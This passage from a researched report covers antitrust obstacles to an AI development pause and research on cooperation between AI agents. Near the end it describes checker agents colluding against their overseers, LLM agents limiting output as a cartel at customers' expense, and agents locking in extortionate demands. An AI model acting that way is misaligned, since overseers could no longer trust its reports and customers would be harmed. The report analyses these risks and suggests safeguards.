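A plaintiff under Section 1 must first prove that the rivals made an agreement. Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause work would also prove the agreement.

| What makes a pause credible | What it could show a court |
|---|---|
| A written commitment | The rivals agreed, and on what terms |
| A duty to tell the others about a failed test | They exchanged sensitive news about unreleased products |
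| Outside checks on compliance | Each could count on the others to hold back |
| Penalties for breaking the promise | None was free to decide for itself |

An assurance contract, which binds nobody until everyone has signed, has the same drawback, because it is written evidence of who agreed to stop competing and when the agreement took effect.

Rivals can, however, lawfully match each other's behaviour without an agreement. If one petrol station raises its price and the station opposite follows, neither has broken Section 1. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can similarly pace without a contract. But racing may also be an equilibrium, so real firms may need to talk before they can settle on pacing, and a court could treat the talks as evidence of an agreement.

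Public promises raise a similar problem. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it expected to slow down if others verifiably did. This was not an agreement, but if OpenAI and Google had replied in the same words and all three had then stopped, a plaintiff could have described the exchange as an offer and two acceptances. When developers state more clearly what they will do and on what condition, they make it easier to coordinate but also easier for a plaintiff to argue that they agreed.

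### The guidance that agencies withdrew

From 2000 to 2024, developers could consult Justice Department and FTC guidelines on collaborations among competitors. The guidelines explained how the agencies would judge joint projects and described "safety zones" for projects the agencies would normally not challenge. One covered collaborations whose participants together held no more than 20% of the market. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent efforts could serve as close substitutes for it.

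Neither zone would have given the leading AI companies much protection. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together have far more than 20% of the market, and few other companies can do comparable work. But the guidelines also provided for applying the rule of reason to some agreements that might otherwise be illegal per se, if these were reasonably necessary to a project that made the participants more efficient. A joint testing programme could have qualified for this treatment more easily than a pause.

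The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. In 2026 they opened a joint public inquiry into new guidelines, and several respondents asked for these to protect safety work by AI developers. Experts were still calling for guidance on the subject in mid-November.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason. A venture that also notifies the agencies is normally liable only for actual damages instead of triple damages. Felstead thinks this law already covers joint design of safety tests and the exchange of technical benchmarks. But it excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a product, so it probably wouldn't cover a pause. Felstead would amend it to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and remain open to review.

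A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The department may reply that it doesn't intend to sue, that it does, or that it declines to say. A favourable letter gives some comfort, but it describes only the department's present intentions and doesn't stop a state or a customer from suing. An unclear reply could leave the company worse off than before it asked.

The president has a more powerful tool in section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which allows companies to make voluntary agreements for national defence with the president's approval and gives them a defence against antitrust claims for carrying these out. Nothing President Trump said in September about a slowdown suggests that he would use section 708 to allow one.

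### What the Schiff and Banks bill would protect

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* in July 2026. The bill goes further than guidance could. It is modeled on a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. A 2025 draft by the Law Reform Institute would have protected only the exchange of information and assistance. The senators' bill would also protect agreements to delay or limit AI.

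The bill applies to six kinds of risk from an AI system:

- China or another listed adversary could steal, copy, develop or use the system in a way that seriously threatens national security.
- It could substantially help someone to make or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons.
- It could disrupt critical infrastructure, with serious effects on security or public health.
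- It could substantially reduce people's ability to monitor, control or shut it down.
- It could improve AI by itself, or substantially help to do so, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these harms.
- It could be open to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits a listed adversary.

Developers may exchange information about these risks if they act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with them. The bill defines this phrase to allow an insubstantial part of the action to serve another purpose. Companies that receive information also need internal controls to limit its use for other purposes.

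The bill would also protect agreements between developers to delay or limit the training, testing, use or release of AI, if their only purpose was to reduce the listed risks. Before starting, the developers would have to send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need the department's approval, and the bill sets no limit on how long the restriction could last.

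The bill does not prevent lawsuits. If sued, the developers would have to prove that their purpose was more likely than not the permitted one. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop a pause that was reasonably likely to increase the listed risks overall. An administration that believed a pause would help China catch up could use this power, and a judge would then have to assess the familiar argument that restraint only helps the less careful.

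Here is how the bill would probably apply to four possible pauses.

| Purpose of the pause | Protected? |
|---|---|
| To fix a model's ability to help make biological weapons | Probably, after notice |
| To slow automated AI research until people can monitor it | Probably, if the developers can show a substantial risk of one of the listed harms |
| To give workers time to adapt to automation | No, because job losses are not on the list |
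| To improve safety and also earn more from existing models | No, if the commercial purpose is more than an insubstantial part |

The test of purpose may be the bill's weakest part. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms pace because it is more profitable than racing, given the danger. A real pause might also let developers spend less on training and sell their current models for longer. Because it could both reduce a grave risk and raise profits, a court would struggle to tell which was the companies' purpose. It might be easier to test what the pause did and whether a shorter or narrower one would have been enough.

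The bill expressly excludes price fixing, market division, monopolisation, boycotts and exchanges of price and cost information from its protection for information sharing, but it has no such list for joint delays. It also does not specify whose AI the developers may limit. Developers might therefore argue that the protection for joint delays allows them to deny computing power to a rival that refuses to pause, which would otherwise look like a boycott. The requirement of an exclusive purpose would rule out many abuses, but Congress could remove the doubt by applying the same exclusions to both protections.

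The Justice Department would also have to keep the notice secret. This would protect details of dangerous capabilities, but it would keep customers and smaller competitors from seeing what the largest developers had agreed. A short public summary could name the participants and give the length of the pause without describing the flaw.

### The defence bill

Schiff and Banks also tried to attach the exemption to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. The Congressional Record (2026) for 13 July prints their amendment. The Senate ordered it to "lie on the table", which kept it available for later consideration without adopting it.

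The amendment is narrower than the separate bill on the point that matters most for a pause. The bill allows developers to "coordinate or enter into agreements" to delay AI, while the amendment allows them to exchange information or assistance to coordinate a delay. A court might read the amendment as protecting the discussion but not any resulting agreement.

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, September 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier that year, before further negotiations. Congress was still settling the bill in early December (*NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain*, Aviation Week, 2026), so no exemption had yet become law through it.

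### The dispute over an exemption

AI companies asked for help with competition law well before they talked seriously about slowing down. In 2024 Anthropic asked the US government for guidance, saying that clearer rules would help determine whether and how developers could work together on safety standards. In September 2026 Amodei called for an exemption that would let rivals coordinate a slower pace of development, and AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption.

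Some lawyers support at least part of this request. Felstead argues that uncertainty deters useful cooperation even where a court would probably allow it, because a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation as well as the likely verdict. Felstead wants a narrow mechanism rather than a general exemption for AI companies, with conditions that would stop them from using it as cover for ordinary collusion. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, favour legislation to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on security risks.

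OpenAI, by contrast, has said that it needs no waiver. Miller also thinks, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, because existing law offers several routes. The disagreement is partly about what the companies want to do. A developer that wants to run joint tests may need no waiver, but one that wants to sign an agreement limiting the speed of development probably does.

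The Trump administration suspects that the companies want to protect themselves from competition. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Regulation could keep new companies out, and an exemption could let the existing ones stop competing with each other. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The administration has also called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

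Hanley and Rao (2026) share the administration's suspicion. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, they call the request for an exemption "a ruse", although they want a structure for talks on AI safety. Cartels have often claimed to serve the public, and the companies asking for an exemption would benefit from weaker competition. Their self-interest doesn't mean they are wrong about the danger, but even an agreement made in good faith can harm customers.

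In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow the release of AI needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Several suggested business review letters. One feared that new technology would soon make any rules Congress wrote obsolete, whereas agencies can change their guidance more easily. Another thought safety needed regulation in advance, because developers had already shown they would not protect the public on their own. At least one would accept an exemption for explicit coordination.

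The answers were anonymous and the Chamber chose the contributors, so they are not a representative sample of antitrust lawyers' opinions. If a court would treat a pause as illegal per se, guidance from the agencies could not change that, and private plaintiffs could still sue. One of the experts also noted that *Professional Engineers* may prevent agencies from weighing safety against competition. Guidance would probably be enough for cooperation on tests, warnings and standards, but a private agreement to pause seems to need a statute.

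### How much cooperation has the law prevented?

Developers have gone ahead with much of the cooperation that carries little legal risk. Without an antitrust exemption, they share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. Felstead's papers cite no antitrust case against AI developers for working together on safety. The Forum's members took 20 months to sign their agreement on sharing information. Legal caution may have lengthened that process, though rivals with valuable secrets might have taken nearly as long without competition law.

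Competition law also explains little about why there was no pause for most of the period since 2018, because the companies did not want an agreement that it could have prevented. A developer can pause by itself without breaking Section 1, but no leading developer did so in response to the 2023 open letter. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its own promise to pause and gave competition as the reason, rather than competition law.

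That changed in the autumn of 2026, when the leaders of several companies said they wanted to coordinate. Competition law now affects the kind of cooperation that a developer cannot achieve alone, and a cautious lawyer would have good reason to advise against signing an agreement. Even with an exemption, the developers would still have to agree on terms, check each other's compliance and deal with competitors who refused to join.

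The companies could show how much the law matters by asking for a business review of a specific proposal. Felstead wrote in 2025 that they had apparently not done so, though nothing prevented them. Their reluctance to ask is only weak evidence that they are insincere, because officials who speak of companies shutting out competitors may well answer no. A detailed proposal would still show whether the companies had agreed on anything that the law could prevent. If they published one that lacked only legal permission, it would be much harder to call the law an excuse.

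Cooperation that the law deters often leaves no record, because a lawyer may reject an idea before anyone writes to a rival. Researchers could get some evidence by interviewing company lawyers in confidence, or by checking whether sharing increases after new guidance appears. For now, competition law looks like a minor obstacle to cooperation on testing and warnings, and a serious one to a speed limit that developers set among themselves. Section 1 would not be an obstacle to a limit imposed by Congress, such as the waiting period Amodei proposed in November.

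### European Union law

An American exemption would not protect developers in Europe, where they also sell their models. In a 2021 article, also titled *AI & Antitrust*, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined forms of cooperation between AI developers, mainly under European Union law. The central rule is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. It expressly mentions limits on production and technical development.

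Under a written exception in European law, an agreement can be lawful if it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. Joint tests would meet these conditions more easily than a pause involving every leading company, which might leave little competition at the frontier.

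The rules have changed since Hua and Belfield wrote. A regulation that took effect in July 2023 automatically exempts many joint research agreements. Competitors generally qualify only if their combined market share is 25% or less, and the exemption does not cover agreements to limit output. The European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, revised the same year, have a chapter on how rivals can agree on sustainability standards but none on AI safety.

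Two earlier cases suggest how a pause might fare under EU competition law. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a plan by Irish beef processors to pay some processors to leave the industry, even though the industry had too much capacity. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. The carmakers had agreed to hold back a technology that would have made their cars cleaner, but had not fixed prices.

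In the EU, as in the United States, a legal duty carries less risk for developers under competition law than a private agreement. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks. Felstead notes that such duties raise safety standards in a coordinated way without companies having to negotiate with each other.

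## Cooperation between the AI systems themselves

So far, people have negotiated for AI developers, but companies increasingly let AI agents act on their behalf. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) note in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* that businesses already use agents to write software and deal directly with customers. An agent that can settle a supply contract might one day negotiate joint tests or a limit on training on a developer's behalf.

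Developers might want this because some promises can be written into a program as instructions, which a rival's program can read before acting. An executive who promises to slow down may later change their mind, and nobody can check for that beforehand. AI agents could also have one advantage over human auditors as inspectors, because a company can delete a copy of an agent once it has reported whether the company complied. A human auditor would still remember the company's secrets.

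### A research programme in four parts

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a field of research on how AI can help people and machines find ways to make each other better off. It divided the abilities this requires into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Many of its examples concern self-driving cars. The last column of the table below suggests what each ability might mean for agents that represent AI developers.

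| Ability | Self-driving cars | Developers' agents |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Judging whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed the car | Estimating what a delay would cost the rival |
| Communication | Warning the cars behind about debris on the road | Describing a flaw without revealing how the model works |
| Commitment | Promising to keep moving if another car makes room | Promising to slow down if the rival does |
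| Institutions | Congestion charges that benefit drivers as a group | Common rules for recording promises and settling disputes |

Commitment matters most in the prisoner's dilemma. Both players already know all the payoffs, so understanding each other better would not help. In the earlier version with two developers, a binding promise from one firm is enough. If firm A commits to being cautious if and only if firm B is, B chooses between a payoff of 4 (both cautious) and 2 (both reckless), so caution becomes its better choice.

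Dafoe and colleagues point out that a conditional promise is hard for one party to set up alone, because it depends on what somebody else does. Most conditional promises in society are probably contracts that several parties sign. Other ways to make a promise binding include staking a reputation on it, handing the decision to a trusted third party, and building the promise into hardware.

### Programs that read each other's code

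Moshe Tennenholtz, a computer scientist, showed how two programs could each make a conditional promise at the same time. In Tennenholtz (2004), *Program Equilibrium*, the players do not choose their moves directly. Each submits a program, and each program can read the other's text before it chooses. Both players can submit this one:

*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

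Suppose firm B has submitted it, and cooperating means being cautious. Firm A's options are then as follows.

| What A submits | What B's program does | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The same program | Cooperates | 4 |
| A program that always defects | Defects | 2 |
| A program that always cooperates | Defects | 0 |

A would get 5 if it defected while B cooperated, but to defect it would have to change its program, and B's program would detect the difference and defect too. The same is true for B, so neither gains by changing. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium. It makes cooperation possible even when the players play only once and can't retaliate later.

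It does not guarantee cooperation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium. Tennenholtz also proved that programs of this type can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. In a game with many possible deals, the players still have to bargain over which one to write into their programs.

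The equilibrium is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one programmer adds a comment, the texts no longer match and both programs defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Two companies that wrote their programs separately would almost never produce identical text. Researchers have therefore looked for programs that respond to what a rival's program does rather than how it is written.

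One solution, which Caspar Oesterheld published in 2019, is for each program to simulate the other. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise, it simulates the rival's program playing against it and copies the rival's move. The rival's program may in turn simulate this one, but the chain ends with probability ε at each step, so it lasts 20 steps on average if ε is 5%. The last program in the chain cooperates and each earlier one copies that move, so both firms' programs cooperate. Against this program, a firm that always defects gets 5 with probability ε and 2 otherwise. At 5%, that averages 2.15, well below the 4 it would get by cooperating. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that such programs respond in the same way to any two rivals that behave identically.

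A program can also look for a mathematical proof that its rival will cooperate with it, and defect if it finds none within a set limit. If the limit is high enough, two such programs will both find a proof and cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's and their code may differ. Andrew Critch showed this in a 2016 paper by extending Löb's theorem, a result in logic about statements that refer to their own provability, to programs with limited computing time.

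A third approach, in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), lets players cooperate with opponents that are similar enough to themselves, not just exact copies. This may suit AI models better, since nobody can read a neural network the way they can read a short program.

Language models can already write programs for games like these. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), the models exchanged code over repeated games, and some of their programs analysed the opponent's code and adapted to it.

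### Revealing a secret on conditions

In these examples, both players know all the payoffs. Real negotiators have secrets, which is one reason worthwhile deals fail. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which a country could prevent a war by proving its strength, but the proof would also expose a weakness.

Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 20. Country 2 would win with probability 80% if its army is strong and 40% if it is weak, so fighting is worth 60 to a strong country 2 and 20 to a weak one. Country 1 believes there is a 30% chance that the army is strong. It can offer 60, which country 2 will accept in either case, and keep 40. Or it can offer 20, which country 2 will accept only if its army is weak. Country 1 then keeps 80 if the army is weak, and goes to war for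 an expected gain of 0 if it is strong. The low offer is worth 56 on average, more than the 40 from the high offer, so country 1 makes it, and a strong country 2 fights.

Country 2 could let inspectors see its army, but they would also learn which of two sites is its weak point. If country 1 then made a sneak attack there, country 1 would gain 10 and country 2 would lose 50. A strong country 2 that had accepted 60 after the inspection would be left with 10, so it would rather fight and get 60. Without an inspection, country 1 would have to guess the site and would lose 20 if it guessed wrong, so it won't make a sneak attack.

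With conditional disclosure, country 2's program reveals the information only to a program that is bound not to attack and to make a stated offer, say 65 if country 2's army is strong and 25 if it is weak. Country 2 then gets 5 more than before, whether its army is strong or weak. Country 1 gets 35 or 75, an average of 63 instead of 56, and there is no war. An AI developer has a similar problem if it can't prove how capable its unreleased model is without showing a rival how it trained the model.

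DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can in principle achieve any efficient outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure while the others punished it. Their version also uses a small chance of unconditional cooperation to keep the programs from waiting for each other forever. This lets a player gain a little by cheating, at most about 2 if the highest payoff in the game is 100 and the chance is 1%.

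They say that no present-day AI system or human institution meets the requirements. Each side has to show that the code it shares will govern its behaviour. Sharing the code must not give away the secret. Either the two have to be stored separately, or copies of the agents have to inspect each other inside a sealed computer that deletes its contents if one of them tries to send out something forbidden. Agents trained by different companies also may not understand each other's promises unless the developers coordinate in advance.

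### Making failure less costly

Two parties can also agree on how to limit the damage if they fail to reach a deal. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A *safe* Pareto improvement does this no matter how the parties would otherwise have bargained, so they don't need to agree on what is fair or predict who would have won.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each sends a representative, who can either demand the desert or hold back. By default, the representatives have armies, and if both demand the desert, they go to war. The countries could instead send them without armies but tell them to treat conflicting demands as being as bad as war. The representatives would then have the same choices and act on the same payoffs, so they should behave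 as they would have with armies. The table gives the actual results for the two countries.

| What the representatives do | With armies | Without armies |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Only the payoffs in the first row change, and they improve for both countries. If each representative made a demand with probability ¼, which is an equilibrium, war would break out one time in 16 and each country would get 0.75 on average. Without armies, each would get 1. Each country has to make its instruction conditional on the other giving the same one, because a country that secretly sent an army against an unarmed rival would get 5 and leave the rival with −5.

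The payoffs in the other rows can sometimes improve too if the parties can pay each other. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example in which each side loses 9 in a clash, but if one player gives way, that player gets 1 and the rival gets 5. In their scheme, the player who gives way concedes even more, so the rival gets 8 and pays 3 back. The rival still ends up with 5, but the other player gets 3 instead of 1. The scheme also reduces each side's loss in a clash from 9 to 2. In randomly generated games, payments made safe improvements possible much more often than earlier methods did.

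The best-known version of the idea for AI agents is a surrogate goal. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves a market. Bob can instruct his agent to treat Alice burning $100 as exactly as bad as the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to work. If Bob's agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat, Bob's business is unharmed.

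Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to build surrogate goals into language models. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and checked whether a model gave in equally often to both. Explaining the idea in the prompt worked much less well than either fine-tuning the model (training it further on examples) or splitting the task into separate steps. In the split version, the model first decided whether it faced a threat to burn money, then rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original. Both methods were about equally good at making the model respond to threats to burn money as it did to ordinary threats, but splitting the task had fewer side effects on the model's other behaviour.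 The fine-tuning used GPT-3.5, a very old model by 2026.

A surrogate goal works only if Alice believes that Bob's agent has it. Even then, she has no particular reason to choose the harmless threat unless Bob also makes the agent a little less willing to give in to the harmful one. More generally, a safe improvement requires instructions that both sides can see and neither can secretly replace. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies a less demanding version, in which the parties can check only afterwards whether everyone kept their promises.

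If failure does less harm, an agent may also be tempted to demand more, much as insurance can make people less careful. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, expects other agents to accept a safe improvement only if it doesn't encourage higher demands. The group is still working out when each party would choose to take part. It also warns that developers could accidentally rule the option out, for example by banning any change to an AI's goals without human approval. In the group's experience, current models mostly reason poorly about the subject, even when given a lot of background.

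### Do newer models cooperate more?

Language models differ widely in how often they cooperate in experiments. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports the largest such experiment, in which 25 models from seven developers played 38 games over a total of 51,906 trials. The models performed similarly in games that reward coordination or thinking several steps ahead, but their rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. People cooperate about 37% of the time in a prisoner's dilemma played once.

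| Developer | Model | Rate of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 48.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% |
| Anthropic | Two small Haiku models | 39–40% |
| Anthropic | Four larger models | 69–71.5% |

OpenAI's small models became much less cooperative from one generation to the next, while Google's became more cooperative. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated far more than GPT-5 Mini, so size seems to matter as well as generation. A company that updated its agent could therefore unintentionally change how it negotiates by a large amount.

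The models also seemed to cooperate for different reasons. In the last of ten rounds, a player can defect without facing retaliation. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in that round, while Gemini 3 Pro, which had cooperated more than half the time until then, never did. An agent that behaves like Gemini 3 Pro might keep an agreement only while it expects to deal with the other party again.

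*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found much less cooperation. It tested six recent models in four games in which each player does better by defecting. When the models played only once, they all defected every time, whatever their size and whether or not they reasoned before answering. Affonso's games lasted several rounds and the models could see earlier rounds, which may explain some of the difference. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) had already found that models trained to reason at length contributed less to a shared fund than other models, even though they could join groups that punished low contributors.

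Tewolde and colleagues then added four arrangements that can give players a reason to cooperate: repeated play, a visible record of past behaviour, a mediator, and contracts. Contracts and mediators worked best. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 3 and the other gets 0. If a contract requires a lone defector to give the other player 1.5, cooperating yields 2 instead of 1.5 when the other player cooperates, and 1.5 instead of 1 when the other player defects, so cooperating is always better. A mediator can achieve something similar by committing to cooperate for both players if both let it decide for them, and to defect for a player who does so alone.

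Repeated play worked much less well when the models kept changing partners. But all the arrangements became more effective when models that earned more grew more common in the population. This matters for developers because competition would tend to remove agents that cooperate only out of goodwill, while agents that cooperate because a contract makes it worthwhile could survive.

Small details can still change a model's behaviour completely. In one game in *The Memory Curse* (2026), a Llama model that answered without reasoning first always cooperated when it saw no earlier rounds, but did so 0.2% of the time when it saw one, 99.3% when it saw three and never when it saw five. Instructions had a similarly large effect on models in the race game. Nobody could safely rely on such an agent to keep an informal understanding.

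### How well the agents bargain

Language models usually reach agreement when they negotiate, but they can take too long to do so. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied negotiations over supply contracts in which each side had private information. The models agreed 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gains before counting the cost of delay. But they took almost three rounds on average, while perfectly rational negotiators would have taken 1.25. After the cost of delay, the models kept 66.2% of the gains, compared with 96.4% for the rational negotiators.

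The models also make poor use of information about the other side. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what the other side wanted. The agents took this into account early in their reasoning but did not reliably get better deals. They often made concessions that the other side valued without asking for something valuable in return, and the opening offers largely determined the final agreements. A company whose agent bargained like this could lose a lot to a rival that opened with an extreme demand.

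Wyse and colleagues tested whether binding contracts help agents cooperate. In their game, two agents cross a board of red and blue squares, and each has to give up a chip of the right colour for every move. One starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they may have to help each other. An agent that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and one that doesn't gets nothing.

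On some boards, the red player can finish alone with 70 points while the blue player needs help. Suppose the blue player lacks one red chip. If the red player gives it away for nothing, the red player ends with 65 points and the blue player with 75. Their combined score rises by 70 points, but the red player has no selfish reason to help. If the blue player can make a binding promise to hand over 10 points at the end, the red player gets 75 and the blue player 65, so both are better off.

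Wyse and colleagues ran the game on 80 boards with six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, each playing against a copy of itself. They tried contracts written as code, which a program carried out, and contracts in ordinary language, which another language model interpreted during play. Agents did poorly on the unequal boards when they could only trade. Contracts they negotiated themselves could raise cooperation beyond what trading achieved. However, the game enforced all these contracts, and companies would have to find another way to enforce theirs.

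An AI system could also help people negotiate without representing either side. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) uses a language model as a neutral go-between that learns through a short conversation what each side wants. This could suit rival developers, who may be more willing to tell a neutral system than each other how much a delay would hurt them. They would still have a reason to exaggerate, and each would want to be sure the other had not built or influenced the go-between.

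### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways in which groups of AI agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but fail to work together. For example, two companies' agents might both try to contain a security breach and undo each other's repairs. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to reach a deal that would have helped them all. In collusion, agents cooperate when people don't want them to, for example by keeping prices high when they should compete. Conflict can occur even if every agent obeys its user, because the users may want different things.

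The ability to make binding commitments can reduce conflict by making promises to cooperate believable, but it can also worsen conflict by making extortion believable. In the earlier bargaining example, an agreement was worth 6 in total, while racing gave the leader 3 and the follower 1. If the leader threatens to race unless it gets 4.9, the follower can doubt the threat, because the leader would rather take 4 than race. But if the leader has irreversibly programmed its agent to race unless the leader gets 4.9, the follower does better by accepting the remaining 1.1 than by refusing and getting 1.

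The follower could likewise program its own agent to race unless it gets 2.9, which would leave the leader slightly more than racing would. If both do this before either can see the other's program, their demands add up to 7.8, and they end up racing although both wanted a deal. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes the same danger with two AI systems that each lock in a demand for 60% of a disputed resource. Each side also has a reason to commit first, since a visible commitment can leave the other with a choice between giving in and disaster. Hammond and colleagues suggest limiting how far agents can bind themselves and keeping people involved in important commitments, but both measures would also weaken some useful promises.

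AI agents may not need an explicit agreement to collude. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) includes a market game in which each firm decides how much to produce. It finds that the agents tend to cooperate if they get the opportunity, which here means limiting output at their customers' expense. The skill that might help two developers' agents agree on safety tests could therefore also help them form a cartel, and competition law might hold the companies responsible.

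Agents could also cooperate with each other against the people they work for. A company may use one AI system to check another's work, but this fails if the checker doesn't report the problems it should. The risk could be greater if two companies relied on agents to verify an agreement, because people at both companies would then depend on the agents' reports. Developers can reduce this risk by using different kinds of checks, keeping records that people can examine, and testing the checkers with planted violations.

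### From games to companies

The theory assumes that a player can see the program that will make its rival's decisions. But developers cannot reliably predict what a frontier model will do from its weights, and they would not show those weights to a competitor. A short program that controlled the model's actions would be easier to read, but the rival would still need proof that the developer was running that program and that no other system was making the decisions. This is much the same problem as verifying a limit on training, and solving it would probably require the same trusted hardware and inspectors.

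An agent's promise also binds a company only as far as the company gives up control. If an agent agrees to stop a training run and an executive can restart it the next morning, the rival can rely on little more than the executive's word. Companies may be reluctant to give up that control. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* describes a study of more than 200 people, who preferred an AI adviser that left them in charge even though they got better results when an AI negotiated for them. A contract enforceable in court could bind the company without giving the agent the final say, if the law allowed the agreement.

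The experiments were also very different from a negotiation between developers. The agents traded chips or points over a few rounds, often with copies of themselves, and many of the models were already old by late 2026. Newer models may bargain much better, but that would not necessarily make agreements easier to reach, since an agent that is better at finding deals may also be better at bluffing and exploiting a weaker negotiator.

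Developers could start with jobs in which a mistake would do little harm. For example, two companies could let an agent read both companies' incident reports on a sealed computer and tell them only whether their models share a flaw. They could first test the agent on flaws they had already disclosed to each other, and delete it when the job was done.
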